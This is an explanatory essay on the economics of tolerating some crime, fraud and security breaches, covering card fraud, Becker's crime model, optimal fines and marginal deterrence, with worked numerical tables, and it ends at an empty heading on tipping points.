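# Optimal Nonzero Levels of Crime and Security Breaches, and Whether the Reasoning Holds for AI

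## The cost argument for tolerating some crime and some breaches

In economics, the optimal level of crime is the amount left once a society has bought all the prevention that is worth its price. That amount is usually above zero. Police, courts, locks and identity checks cost money, and once the cheap and effective measures are in place, each further one tends to prevent less harm than the one before. At some point the next dollar of prevention prevents less than a dollar of harm. Spending past that point still reduces crime, but it leaves society worse off. Economists apply the same reasoning to accidents, pollution and security breaches, in which an intruder gets into a computer system or takes data without permission.

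The legal scholar Gregory Keating, a critic of the rule, states it clearly and briefly in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018). He describes the aim as minimizing the combined cost of precautions and the harms they fail to prevent. Too little precaution leaves harms that would have been cheap to avoid, while too much means spending more on safety than it is worth.

Cost here means everything people give up for prevention, including money, time and freedom. Airport security lines take time, and a police force able to stop every burglary would need the power to watch everyone. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials declared that no price was too high to prevent another attack on aviation. Cory Doctorow's blog post *Every complex ecosystem has parasites* (Pluralistic, 2025) recounts the security expert Bruce Schneier's standard reply that they should then ground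 all civilian aircraft forever. Nobody wanted to do that, so there was a limit to what people would give up to prevent another attack.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a break-in at a warehouse would cost its owner $1 million, and without protection the chance of one is 10 percent a year. The expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability, or $100,000 a year. The owner can buy guards and alarms in units of $10,000 a year, or close the warehouse and give up the $200,000 a year it earns.

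| Yearly cost of prevention | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Total cost | Expected loss avoided by the last $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | – |
| $10,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| $20,000 | 3.5% | $35,000 | $55,000 | $25,000 |
| **$30,000** | **2%** | **$20,000** | **$50,000** | **$15,000** |
| $40,000 | 1.2% | $12,000 | $52,000 | $8,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.8% | $8,000 | $58,000 | $4,000 |
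| $200,000 (warehouse closed) | 0% | $0 | $200,000 | – |

The total is lowest at $30,000. The third unit of protection is worth buying because it costs $10,000 and saves $15,000, but the fourth costs $10,000 and saves only $8,000. The owner is left with a 2 percent chance of a break-in each year. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen protection is in place. The owner could reduce it further or eliminate it, but doing so would cost more than it saved.

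If x is spending on prevention and H(x) is the expected loss that remains, the total cost is x + H(x). When H falls steeply at first and then flattens out, the total is lowest where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, or −H′(x) = 1. A best choice of this kind, with some prevention and some remaining harm, is called an interior optimum.

The best choice may be to spend nothing on prevention or to eliminate the risk entirely. If the first dollar of prevention saves less than a dollar, the owner should buy none. If the last dollar needed to eliminate the risk saves more than a dollar, the owner should spend it. Economists call a best choice at either extreme a corner solution. An anonymous book reviewer for the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) gives an example in which the best choice was to spend nothing. As a teenager, the reviewer sold trading cards on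 eBay, where buyers could get a refund by falsely claiming that a package never arrived. If a false claim cost $5 and happened in 5 percent of sales, the expected loss was 25 cents a sale. Proof of delivery cost 50 cents, and the reviewer did without it.

Comparing 50 cents with 25 is sensible for someone who makes hundreds of small sales, because the losses average out. Making the same comparison for the warehouse assumes risk neutrality, which means judging a gamble by its expected value alone, whatever the spread of its outcomes. The table therefore treats a 2 percent chance of losing $1 million as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $20,000. A warehouse owner whom a $1 million loss would bankrupt might well go on to buy the fourth or fifth unit. People who insure their houses make a similar choice, since insurers on average collect more than they pay out. The warehouse owner could still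 have an interior optimum, though probably at a different level of spending.

### Payment card fraud

The best-known version of the argument outside economics is Patrick McKenzie's *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022), which concerns stolen card numbers. McKenzie writes about finance and technology and worked for several years at the payments company Stripe. He later acknowledged, in *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, that the title echoes a line in *Lying for Money*, Dan Davies's book on financial fraud. Davies reasoned that an economy has to check some things but cannot check everything. Checking costs money and trust is productive, so deciding how much to check also roughly determines how much fraud the economy will have.

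In this type of fraud, a thief gets a card number and uses it to buy goods from an online shop. When the cardholder complains, the card's issuer refunds the money and recovers it from the shop's payment processor, which recovers it from the shop. The shop usually absorbs the loss as an ordinary business expense. McKenzie put the worldwide cost at roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year.

A shop could push its own share of that close to zero. In McKenzie's example, it could insist that every new customer come in person and give a firm handshake. This would keep out professional gangs on other continents, but also most customers. In practice, a shop may ask for the billing address as well as the shipping address, require an account, text a code to the buyer's phone, or have an employee call before the goods go out. Each of these checks stops some thieves but also makes some honest buyers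 give up. McKenzie reports that removing fields from a checkout form almost always raises the share of visitors who complete a purchase. Much of the cost of preventing fraud in this trade is therefore lost sales, which don't appear on any invoice.

How much fraud a shop should tolerate depends on its margin, the share of the price left after paying for the item. A software seller with a 90 percent margin spends $10 to fill a $100 order, so it gains $90 if the buyer is honest and loses $10 if the buyer is a thief. Accepting the order is profitable on average if the chance of fraud is below 90 percent. A game console seller with a 10 percent margin gains $10 from an honest buyer and loses $90 to a thief, so it should refuse any $100 order whose chance of fraud is above 10 percent. With a margin m and a chance of fraud p, the expected gain per dollar of price is (1 − p)m − p(1 − m), which simplifies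 to m − p. This leaves out fees for disputed payments, which lower both limits. According to McKenzie, game, streaming and software companies, whose margins often exceed 90 percent, will tolerate a great deal of fraud to avoid losing customers, whereas sellers of Apple hardware or consoles may hold every first order until they have spoken to the buyer.

The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for online sellers. On average, the merchants rejected 5.2 percent of orders on suspicion of fraud, and 3.5 percent of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent. Sixty-five percent put their rate of wrongly refused orders between 2 and 10 percent. With any one system of checks, a merchant can accept fewer fraudulent orders only by refusing more legitimate ones, and vice versa.

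Better systems can reduce both fraud and rejected orders. Members of the Council, a trade body, reported fraud in 0.3 percent of accepted orders and rejected 2.8 percent of orders, while other large merchants reported 4.0 and 5.2 percent, respectively. The comparison included only 63 members, and they are more often North American firms selling digital goods, so the two groups are not quite alike. But the members also screened 83 percent of their orders by software, compared with 52 percent for the other merchants. It seems likely that many merchants are not at the lowest total cost and could have both less fraud and fewer offended customers.

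Law can also force the choice. Since 2020, European rules have required extra proof of the buyer's identity for many electronic payments. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), reported with the European Central Bank that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require such proof. Payments abroad probably differ in other ways, so the checks may not explain the whole gap. Fraud also continued despite the checks, with losses of €1.329 billion in 2024 on cards issued in the area. Criminals have turned to exempt payments and to tricking payers into approving transactions themselves.

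McKenzie extends the argument to tax evasion and to fraud against public benefits, where the main drawback of prevention is often delay. He argues that the United States was right to pay out emergency aid in 2020 without identity checks that would have taken twelve weeks to build, because people needed paychecks in the first week. Doctorow puts fraud in Social Security, which serves more than 65 million people, at well below 1 percent. He argues that eliminating it would take either far more money than the fraud costs or rules so simple that they shut out millions of people with unusual names, addresses or work histories.

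The amount of prevention that is best for a private seller can still be wrong for everyone else. McKenzie concedes this for identity theft, where a firm can save money on identity checks while strangers bear part of the loss, and he sees room for regulation there. Public policy should also count the harm to people who had no say in how much prevention to buy.

### What "optimal" means

Many people who accept all of this still dislike the phrase. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that the best amount of fraud is zero, but the best amount of defense is less than it would take to eliminate fraud. Another commenter replied by asking in what sense zero is best if the best defense does not achieve it.

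The objector and the economist mean different things by the "best" amount of fraud. The objector means the amount one would choose if prevention were free, which both agree is zero. The economist means the best level attainable given what prevention costs. If either ran the warehouse, they would spend $30,000 and accept a 2 percent chance of a break-in, though neither thinks a burglary does the owner any good. The objector's zero is better called "ideal" and the economist's 2 percent "optimal."

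McKenzie's wording can make fraud itself sound desirable. He compares a fraud manager who aims for zero fraud with a marketing manager who aims to spend zero on marketing, and says that a business should "welcome" some fraud. But the extra profit comes from honest customers whom stricter checks would have driven away, not from the thieves. If a shop found a free way to stop the thieves without troubling anyone else, it should use it. Nor does an optimum above zero justify whatever level of fraud exists. In a later essay, *APIs of evil* (February 2026), McKenzie calls committing fraud "an evil act" and attacks Minnesota for failing to stop fraud in its child care program, where state investigators believed that more than half of the payments to daycare centers were fraudulent.

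The objectors do have one substantive point. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that, before vaccines, one could have defended a nonzero optimal rate of smallpox by citing the cost of quarantine. The right response was to develop a vaccine. The optimum depends on the available tools and their prices, and it can fall to zero when prevention becomes cheap enough. Some writers on fraud rule this out too quickly. *The Persistent Limits of Fraud Prevention in Historical Perspective*, a law review essay, draws on premodern England to argue that societies have long balanced some fraud against the cost of preventing it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary of the essay, *How History Sheds Light on the Limits of Fraud Prevention*, adds that the balance point "never represents zero fraud". That is a fair reading of the history of commerce, but "never" is too strong as a matter of logic.

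Keating denies that physical harm to people has an optimal level, because adding up costs and benefits across a population ignores who benefits and who gets hurt. The warehouse owner pays for the guards and also suffers the burglary, so the owner can weigh one loss against the other. But when one group profits from an activity and another is maimed by it, a low total cost does little for the injured. Keating points out that some American laws already require more than the cost argument would. For example, a 1996 statute on pesticide residues in food requires a reasonable certainty of no harm, whatever the expense. One can reply that resources are limited under any moral theory, and that money spent on one danger is not available for another. Still, the cost argument assumes that losses to different people can be added together, and someone who rejects that premise has no reason to accept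 the result.

How widely the argument for tolerating some crime and some breaches applies depends on which costs and benefits are counted. Gary Becker's model of crime and the Gordon-Loeb model of security spending both derive the conclusion mathematically, from assumptions about how offenders respond to punishment and how quickly additional protection becomes less effective. Two questions are which of those assumptions the result depends on, and whether it still holds for an unrecoverable failure, as some people fear from advanced AI, after which no one would be able to absorb the loss and adjust the spending.

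## How the economics of crime derives a positive number of offenses

The warehouse example assumed a chance of a break-in for each level of spending without explaining why burglars respond to guards and alarms. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Gary Becker (1974) modeled them as responding the way buyers respond to a higher price. In his model, people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of the same time and effort. Becker assumed only that criminals face different costs and benefits from other people, not that they want different things. The government can deter crime by making punishment more likely or more severe, but it has to pay for both. Becker asked how much enforcement and punishment it should use or, in a version he admitted sounds stranger, how many offenses society should permit.

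### Adding up the losses

Becker's answer is the number that makes society's total loss from crime as small as possible. He writes the loss as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

where

- O is the number of offenses;
- D(O) is their net harm, meaning the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders;
- p is the probability that an offense ends in a conviction;
- C(p, O) is the cost of the police and courts needed to achieve that probability;
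- f is the punishment of a convicted offender, expressed in money;
- b is the cost to society of each dollar's worth of punishment.

The last term is the total cost of punishment. Courts punish pO offenses, and each punishment costs society bf. For a fine, b is roughly zero, because the money the offender loses goes to someone else. For prison, b is above one, because the prisoner loses earnings and freedom, and taxpayers also pay for the guards and the building.

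Many people dispute subtracting the offender's gain from the victim's harm, at least for violent crimes. The subtraction also seems to leave no net harm from theft, since a thief who takes $500 gains what the victim loses. Becker replies that thieves use up time and equipment, and risk years in prison, to get the money. If theft is a competitive business, these costs will roughly equal what the thieves take, so the value of stolen goods is a reasonable first estimate of what society wastes on theft.

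The government controls p and f, and offenses fall when either rises, so it could reduce crime almost at will by convicting nearly everyone and making the punishment exceed any possible gain. But a higher p requires more police and courts. In 1965 the United States spent more than $3 billion on them, and about $500 for each reported case of the seven major felonies. A higher f means longer sentences, which cost money whenever b is above zero. Past some point these costs grow faster than the harm from crime shrinks.

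### Becker's two conditions

To find the lowest loss, Becker asks what happens to L when the government changes f slightly and when it changes p slightly. At the best policy neither change helps. After some rearranging, the two conditions are

D′ + C′ = bpf(1/ε_f − 1)

D′ + C′ + C_p/O_p = bpf(1/ε_p − 1)

Here D′ + C′ is the cost of one more offense, counting its net harm and the extra work for police and courts. Offenses fall by ε_f percent when punishment becomes 1 percent more severe, and by ε_p percent when the probability of conviction, p, rises by 1 percent. C_p and O_p are the effects of a higher p on enforcement costs and the number of offenses, respectively.

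The condition for f compares the harm from an extra offense with the money that lighter sentences save. Suppose there are 1,000 offenses a year, punishment costs society an average of $2,000 per offense, and ε_f is 0.5. If judges shorten every sentence by 0.2 percent, about one more offense will occur, but the total cost of punishment will fall by about $2,000 because every convicted offender serves slightly less time. Society gains from the lighter sentences if the extra offense costs victims, police and courts less than $2,000, and should lengthen sentences if it costs more.

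The condition for p works the same way, except that lowering p also saves money on police. The term C_p/O_p represents this saving and is negative because a higher p raises costs and reduces offenses. An additional offense therefore costs less when it results from less policing than when it results from lighter sentences.

If the punishment is a fine, so that b is zero, and catching and convicting offenders is free, both conditions reduce to D′ = 0, meaning that the last offense harms its victim exactly as much as it benefits the offender. Economists apply the same rule to a factory that pollutes. If every offense harms its victim more than it benefits the offender, no offense meets this condition, and the government should set penalties high enough to stop them all.

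Becker's model can produce zero offenses when capture, trial and punishment cost almost nothing. Once they cost something, raising p or f enough to stop the last few offenses can cost more than the harm those offenses would do. Becker concludes that society should deter every offense of a very damaging kind if catching, convicting and punishing the offenders costs relatively little. This cost is relative to the damage, so even expensive enforcement can be justified if the crime does enough harm.

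### Why a high fine and a low chance of capture save money

If one offender in ten has to pay a $1,000 fine, the expected fine is $100, the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it. If one offender in a hundred has to pay a $10,000 fine, the expected fine is also $100. Risk-neutral offenders will treat the two policies alike, so the number of offenses will not change. But the second policy requires catching only a tenth as many people, which takes fewer police.

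*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives a short proof that the best fine is the most an offender could pay, which in its model is everything the offender owns. If the fine is any lower, the government can raise it and reduce the probability of capture, keeping the expected fine the same. Nobody's behavior changes, but enforcement costs less, so the lower fine cannot have been the best one. Some offenders own less than the harm they do, and fines alone cannot deter them properly.

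Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, quote the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's summary of where this leads, "hang offenders with probability zero". They found that the result also holds under two theories that fit people's actual choices about risk better than the standard one, including a version of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. The reasons why no country behaves this way must therefore be something other than the standard theory's unrealistic account of how people handle risk.

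Actual fines are far below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell report that the US penalty for underpaying income tax was usually about 20 percent of the unpaid amount, and that the government audited 1.7 percent of individual returns in 1995. A taxpayer who underpaid by a dollar could therefore expect to pay, on average, about two cents in tax and penalty. Polinsky and Shavell think governments could double many such fines, cut enforcement and deter just as much crime. That seems right for parking and taxes, but there are good reasons not to raise fines all the way to the maximum.

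One reason to prefer a moderate fine is that people dislike risk. Suppose someone has $10,000 and their satisfaction from money equals its square root, so each additional dollar matters less than the one before. A certain fine of $1,900 reduces their satisfaction from 100 to 90. A 10 percent chance of losing the whole $10,000 reduces it by the same amount on average, so the two penalties deter equally well. But the government collects $1,900 per offense from the certain fine and an average of only $1,000 from the risky one. Taxpayers must make up the $900 difference, and the offender is no better off. The moderate fine is therefore better if catching everyone costs less than $900 more per offense than catching one in ten.

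Becker reached the opposite conclusion about risk-averse offenders. In his formula a fine costs society nothing, and these offenders fear a small chance of ruin more than a moderate fine, so extreme penalties look even more attractive. Polinsky and Shavell disagree because they count the offender's exposure to risk as a loss, which Becker does not. They define social welfare as the sum of everyone's expected well-being, including that of offenders. The case for moderate fines is even stronger when courts make mistakes, because extreme fines then also threaten law-abiding people, who usually far outnumber offenders.

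Becker had other reasons to expect moderate penalties. Early studies of seven felonies suggested that the probability of conviction deters people more than the length of the sentence does, which in his model means that offenders enjoy risk. A harsher but less likely punishment deters them less, so the government can't cut the probability of conviction as far as the simple argument implies. He also noted that society may consider it unfair to ruin one offender while a hundred others go free for the same offense.

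Juries can also undo the policy. English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries set severe punishments, including death, for many lesser crimes, but courts seldom carried out the death penalty for them. Becker recognized that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think the punishment is too harsh, so a larger punishment f makes a given probability of conviction p harder to achieve. *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) models this problem. If a court must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Maximum penalties for all offenses may then encourage crime, and the best fines rise with the severity of the offense.

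Offenders also respond to higher stakes by working harder to escape punishment, for example by hiding evidence, hiring better lawyers or bribing officials. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, found that this could raise or lower the best fine. If fewer offenders are caught, the state spends less on imposing fines, but the expected fine may also fall, which would weaken deterrence. But if larger fines lead people to hide more of their money, fines become more expensive to collect as they grow, and the best fine is lower.

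Finally, police often look for many offenses at once. An officer parked beside a road may see one driver litter and another run a red light. There have to be enough patrols to deter the most dangerous driving, for which the fine may already be at its maximum. Raising the fine for littering and removing patrols would save money but would also let dangerous drivers escape. With the patrols already there, a moderate fine is enough to deter littering.

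### Why the expected fine should be less than the harm

Suppose the fine is already as high as it can go, and the government has only to choose the probability of capture. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, proved that the government should choose a probability that makes the expected fine less than the harm. If the two were equal, someone whose offense would do $60 of damage would commit it only if it were worth more than $60 to them. With a lower expected fine, they might commit it even if it were worth less.

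The proof concerns people who are just barely deterred. When the expected fine equals the harm, they would gain almost as much from the offense as their victims would lose. If the government slightly lowers the probability of capture, these people will offend, but the net loss to society from each of them is close to zero. The government saves money on enforcement, so a small reduction is always worth making.

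The same reasoning shows where to stop. As the probability falls further, the new offenders are people who gain less and less from doing the same harm, so each one costs society more. If h is the harm, F the maximum fine and N(p) the share of people deterred at probability p, the best probability satisfies

(h − pF) × N′(p) = C′(p)

The left side is the number of additional people a small increase in p would deter, multiplied by the net harm each would have done. The right side is the cost of that increase, which is positive because enforcement costs rise with p. N′(p) is also positive, because a higher p deters more people. Therefore h − pF must be positive, which means the expected fine pF is less than h.

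Economists call the outcome underdeterrence because some people commit acts from which they gain less than others lose. The government could deter them, but enforcement would cost more than the harm it prevented.

### A worked example

Suppose each person in a large population has one chance to commit the same offense. Each offense does 60 of harm, and people's gains from it are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The maximum fine is 100. Enforcement costs 50p² per person in the population, where p is the probability of catching an offender, so catching a few offenders is cheap and catching all of them is expensive. Everyone is risk neutral and offends if the gain exceeds the expected fine of 100p.

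The offense should be one that is sometimes worth committing. Polinsky and Shavell mention a person who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. The food could be worth far more to someone lost and hungry than to the cabin's owner.

| Chance of paying the fine | Expected fine | Share who offend | Gains minus harm | Enforcement cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | −10 | 0 | −10 |
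| 20% | 20 | 80% | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| **30%** | **30** | **70%** | **3.5** | **4.5** | **−1** |
| 40% | 40 | 60% | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 60% | 60 | 40% | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| 100% | 100 | 0% | 0 | 50 | −50 |

The last three columns are averages per person in the population. They exclude fines, because one person's payment is another's revenue. At a probability of 30 percent, for example, the 70 percent who offend each gain 65 on average and cause 60 of harm, for a net gain of 5 per offender, or 3.5 per person. Enforcement costs 4.5 per person, so the net result is −1.

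For any p, the net result is −10 + 60p − 100p². It is highest at p = 0.3, where its slope, 60 − 200p, is zero. The best expected fine is therefore 30, half the harm, and 70 percent of people offend.

Of those 70 percentage points, 40 are people with gains between 60 and 100, who gain more from the offense than the victim loses. A government that counts gains and losses equally would let them go ahead even if enforcement were free. The other 30 points are people with gains between 30 and 60, whose offenses do more harm than good. These offenses are the underdeterrence in the example, and the government tolerates them because stopping them costs too much.

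Cutting the probability of punishment from 60 to 59 percent adds offenders who gain an average of 59.5 and do 60 of harm each. This loses 0.005 per person in the population but saves 0.595 on enforcement, more than a hundred times as much. At 30 percent, another one-point cut is no longer worthwhile, because it would lose 0.305 and save only 0.295.

A government that set the expected fine equal to the harm would end up at −10, no better than one with no enforcement. Only people who gain more than 60 would offend, which is the ideal behavior, but the cost of enforcement would use up the entire benefit.

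In the example, larger fines also make deterrence less costly. With a maximum fine of 50, an expected fine of 30 would require a 60 percent chance of capture and cost 18 instead of 4.5. With a maximum of 200, the best policy is to catch 24 percent of offenders, which raises the expected fine to 48 and lowers the share who offend to 52 percent. As the maximum fine grows, the expected fine approaches 60 and the underdeterrence disappears, but the 40 percent whose gains exceed the harm still offend.

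The proof assumes that enforcement costs depend only on p, the probability of detection, as the cost of patrols roughly does. If prosecuting each offender also costs money, a lower p can raise total costs because more people offend, and Polinsky and Shavell concede that the result might then reverse. Their later paper on enforcement costs gives an example in which the expected fine should exceed the harm. A polluter does $10,000 of damage, has a 50 percent chance of detection, and costs the state $3,000 to fine. The expected cost to everyone else is $11,500, which is the damage plus half the cost of imposing the fine. Polinsky and Shavell therefore set the fine at $23,000, so that the expected fine is also $11,500.

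Prison similarly complicates the result because a shorter sentence saves money on each prisoner but may increase the number of prisoners. The best policy can therefore deter too few people or too many. The 1984 paper also allows for complete deterrence when no offender's gain exceeds the harm.

### Why lesser crimes should carry lesser penalties

The analysis so far assumes that each person is considering only one offense. Most criminals can choose among several, and a penalty that discourages one may encourage another. Stigler (1974, first published 1970), responding to Becker in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, made this the main reason for limiting punishment. He observed that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If the penalty for minor assault is death, someone who has already committed an assault faces no additional penalty for murder.

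Economists call the remedy marginal deterrence. Penalties must rise with harm, so that a person who is going to commit some crime still has a reason to choose a less serious one. Since the worst crimes can carry no more than the maximum penalty, lesser crimes must carry less.

A thief might choose between a small theft that does 60 of harm and a large one that does 160. The small theft is worth 50 to the thief and the large one 55, and the chance of capture is 30 percent for both. If both carry the maximum fine of 100, the expected fine is 30 for either. The thief nets 20 from the small theft and 25 from the large one, so commits the large one. If the government lowers the fine for small thefts to 70, the expected fine drops to 21. The thief then nets 29 from the small theft and switches to it, which reduces the harm by 100.

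The lower fine also leads some people to steal who otherwise would not. Someone who would gain 25 from a small theft and has no interest in a large one is deterred by an expected fine of 30, but not by one of 21. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many people start stealing and how many switch from large thefts to small ones. Polinsky and Shavell show in a model with two crimes that the expected fine for the lesser one should be below the harm it does, even when the government could easily raise it. When the expected fine equals the harm, lowering it slightly draws in people who gain about as much from the lesser crime as the harm they cause. It also leads some people to commit the lesser crime instead of the worse one, which the maximum fine does not deter enough. Society therefore accepts more small offenses in order to have fewer large ones.

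The government can also make capture more likely for worse crimes. A kidnapper has more reason to spare the victim if the police search harder for kidnappers who kill. In Becker's figures for the United States in 1960, about 58 percent of known murders and manslaughters led to a conviction, but only 13 percent of known burglaries did. Killers released from state prisons had served about ten years on average, and burglars about two.

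## When the optimal number of offenses falls to zero

In the example of an offense that does 60 of harm, the best policy let 70 percent of people commit it, partly because the government counted what they gained. A government that ignores offenders' gains would prefer that no one commit the offense. Economists have argued since 1970 about whether those gains should count.

### Whether an offender's gain should count

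Becker counted offenders' gains because he saw crime as one of many activities that harm other people, like pollution. A factory's profits matter when regulators decide how much smoke to allow, and he treated a burglar's profits the same way. Stigler asked what evidence there was that society values the enjoyment an offender gets from murder, rape or arson. He conceded that a crime sometimes helps someone, as when an arsonist's fire warms neighboring houses, but thought such benefits too rare and too small to justify limiting punishment.

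In *The social value of crime?*, Lewin and Trumbull (1990) objected to treating criminal law as a list of prices for harmful acts. They argued that when a society makes an act criminal, it has already judged the act to have no social value. The stigma of a conviction is part of the punishment, and it also teaches people what they must not do. On this view, an economist who counts the offender's gain as a social benefit is overruling the law while claiming only to study its enforcement.

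The legal scholar David Friedman counts criminals' gains like anyone else's. In *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, Miceli (2021) quotes his argument that if economists first sort people into the deserving and the undeserving, and then ignore benefits to the undeserving, every rule against the undeserving will look efficient. Their conclusion will only repeat the moral judgment they started with. Some offenses seem worth allowing. In *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count?*, Friedman (1993) suggests that governments don't confiscate speeders' cars partly because nobody is sure that everyone should always keep to the limit.

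Miceli argues that who counts as the offender and who as the victim depends on the law. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farm, and each animal destroys $15 of crops. The first animal is worth $40 to the rancher, the second $30, the third $20 and the fourth $10, so the best herd size is three. If the law forbids straying and sets a fine of $15 an animal, the rancher will keep three and pay $45. The law could instead let cattle roam and forbid the farmer to kill them, with a fine equal to the rancher's loss. If the herd starts at four, the farmer will kill one, paying $10 to save $15 of crops, and three will again remain. The rancher is the offender under the first law and the farmer under the second, so it is hard to say in advance whose gain should count for nothing. Miceli extends this argument to people who break unjust laws on principle. It is convincing for cattle and civil disobedience,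 but much less so for murder, where few people think the law could equally well have protected the killer.

Steven Shavell offered a compromise, which Miceli also quotes, that fits common judgments better than either extreme. He observed that society gives little weight to an offender's enjoyment of the victim's suffering, but is more willing to count a gain such as arriving somewhere on time.

The dispute matters less for theft than it first appears, because theft is a net loss even if the thief's gain counts in full. Becker pointed out that thieves use up time and equipment worth roughly as much as they take. Friedman adds that someone who values a television more than its owner does could buy it. By stealing it, the thief saves the price, but the owner loses the same amount, and the thief's effort and the owner's burglar alarm are wasted.

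### The worked example without the gains

Friedman imagines a television worth $500 to its owner and $400 to a thief. He supposes that preventing the theft would cost $200. If the thief's gain counts, the theft costs society $100 and is not worth preventing. If the gain doesn't count, the theft costs $500 and is worth preventing. If prevention cost $600, it would not be worthwhile either way.

Polinsky and Shavell likewise write of their model that if society did not count the gains from some type of harmful conduct, it would want more deterrence of that conduct, "possibly complete" deterrence. This would tend to call for heavier penalties and a higher chance of capture.

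In the earlier example, enforcement costs 50p² per person and a share 1 − p of people offend, where p is the probability of catching an offender. Without the gains, society's loss per person is the harm plus the cost of enforcement:

L = 60(1 − p) + 50p²

The table also shows the loss when better technology reduces the cost of enforcement to 20p².

| Chance of paying the fine | Share who offend | Harm | Total loss if enforcement costs 50p² | Total loss if enforcement costs 20p² |
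|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | 80% | 48 | 50 | 48.8 |
| 40% | 60% | 36 | 44 | 39.2 |
| 60% | 40% | 24 | **42** | 31.2 |
| 80% | 20% | 12 | 44 | 24.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 50 | **20** |

When the cost is 50p², the best probability is 60 percent, twice what it was when gains counted. The 40 percent of people who gain more than 60 still offend. The government no longer thinks their offenses are worthwhile, but raising the probability from 60 to 61 percent would cost 0.605 and prevent only 0.6 of harm.

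If enforcement costs 20p², the best probability of catching an offender is 100 percent, because even the last increase, from 99 to 100 percent, costs 0.398 and prevents 0.6 of harm. This is a corner solution, in which nobody offends. If enforcement costs kp², the best probability is 30/k when k is above 30, and 100 percent when k is 30 or less.

The proof that some underdeterrence is best relied on offenders who gain almost as much as their victims lose, because letting them offend costs society almost nothing. When gains don't count, every offense costs the full 60, including the last. The term pF, the gain of the last person deterred, drops out of the condition for the best probability, which becomes

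h × N′(p) = C′(p)

The best number of offenses is zero if deterring even the last offender prevents more harm than it adds in cost.

If offenders' gains counted, cheap enforcement would not be enough to bring the optimal number of offenses to zero. At a cost of 20p², the best probability of capture would be about 43 percent, and 57 percent of people would offend. But if nobody could gain more than 50 from the offense, a 50 percent probability of capture would stop everyone and would be worth its cost, even with gains counted. The optimal number of offenses can therefore fall to zero without anyone deciding whose gains count, provided that every offense does more harm than good and enforcement is cheap enough.

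The optimal number of offenses can also be above zero solely because of the cost of enforcement. Stigler refused to count the gains from serious crimes, yet he gave one decisive reason for incomplete enforcement: "enforcement is costly." Friedman, who does count gains, explains the treatment of murder in the same way. A government that declines to increase the penalty for murder might want to prevent all murders but be unwilling to pay what that would cost. A policy model by Durlauf and Nagin leaves out gains from crime and weighs the crime rate only against the costs of police and prisons.

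Some models rule out corner solutions by assumption. Becker restricted how enforcement costs rise so that the best policy would not lie at a "corner," and admitted that one of his three restrictions was much less plausible than the others. Rasmusen's model of false convictions uses standard assumptions to exclude a best penalty of zero or the maximum. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, but they also mean that an interior optimum may come from the assumptions rather than from facts about crime.

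Offenders' dislike of risk can be another reason to deter more of them. Risking a large fine harms an offender who dislikes risk, and society avoids that loss if the person obeys the law. Polinsky and Shavell credit this point to Kaplow (1992), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, a paper on acts that "definitely are undesirable."

### Penalties that courts seldom have to impose

Stronger enforcement can sometimes cost less in total, because people who obey the law don't need to be caught or punished. In one of Friedman's examples, an offense costs its victim $1,000, and catching and punishing an offender costs half the penalty. At a penalty of $1,000, there are 100 offenses a year and enforcement costs $50,000. Raising the penalty to $1,100 reduces offenses to 50 and the cost of enforcement to $27,500. The 50 people deterred would each have gained slightly more than their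 victims lost, about $2,500 more in all, but the government saves $22,500, so society is $20,000 better off. In Friedman's extreme case, a country punishes shoplifting with death and nobody shoplifts, though the danger of convicting an innocent person is reason enough not to adopt that policy.

How the law defines liability can also keep penalties rare. Under what Polinsky and Shavell call strict liability, anyone who causes harm pays. Under a fault-based rule, people pay only if they fall below a standard of behavior, for example by failing to install pollution equipment that would have cost less than the damage. If the penalty is large and likely enough, everyone will meet the standard and nobody will be punished.

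This matters most when the penalty is prison. Under strict liability, a government has to imprison some of the people who gain too much from the offense to be deterred. Under a fault-based rule, it can threaten prison without imprisoning anyone, though it still has to pay for police who can catch violators. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that fault-based rules are better when punishment is costly.

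Such a rule can reduce offenses to zero without reducing harm. In the original example with gains counted, the best expected fine was 30, and 70 percent of people offended. Suppose the law now forbids the act only to people who would gain less than 30 from it. They face an expected fine of 30 and obey, while the other 70 percent go ahead lawfully. Everyone behaves as before and the victims suffer just as much, but the share of people who offend falls from 70 percent to zero. If the penalty were prison instead of a fine, the change would save a great deal, because forbidding the act to everyone, with the same 30 percent chance of capture, would imprison 21 percent of the population.

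A fault-based rule is also harder for courts to apply. Under strict liability, they need to know only the harm, but to judge fault in this model they must also know what the offender stood to gain. They will make mistakes, so some people will be punished even when everyone tries to comply.

### Tipping points

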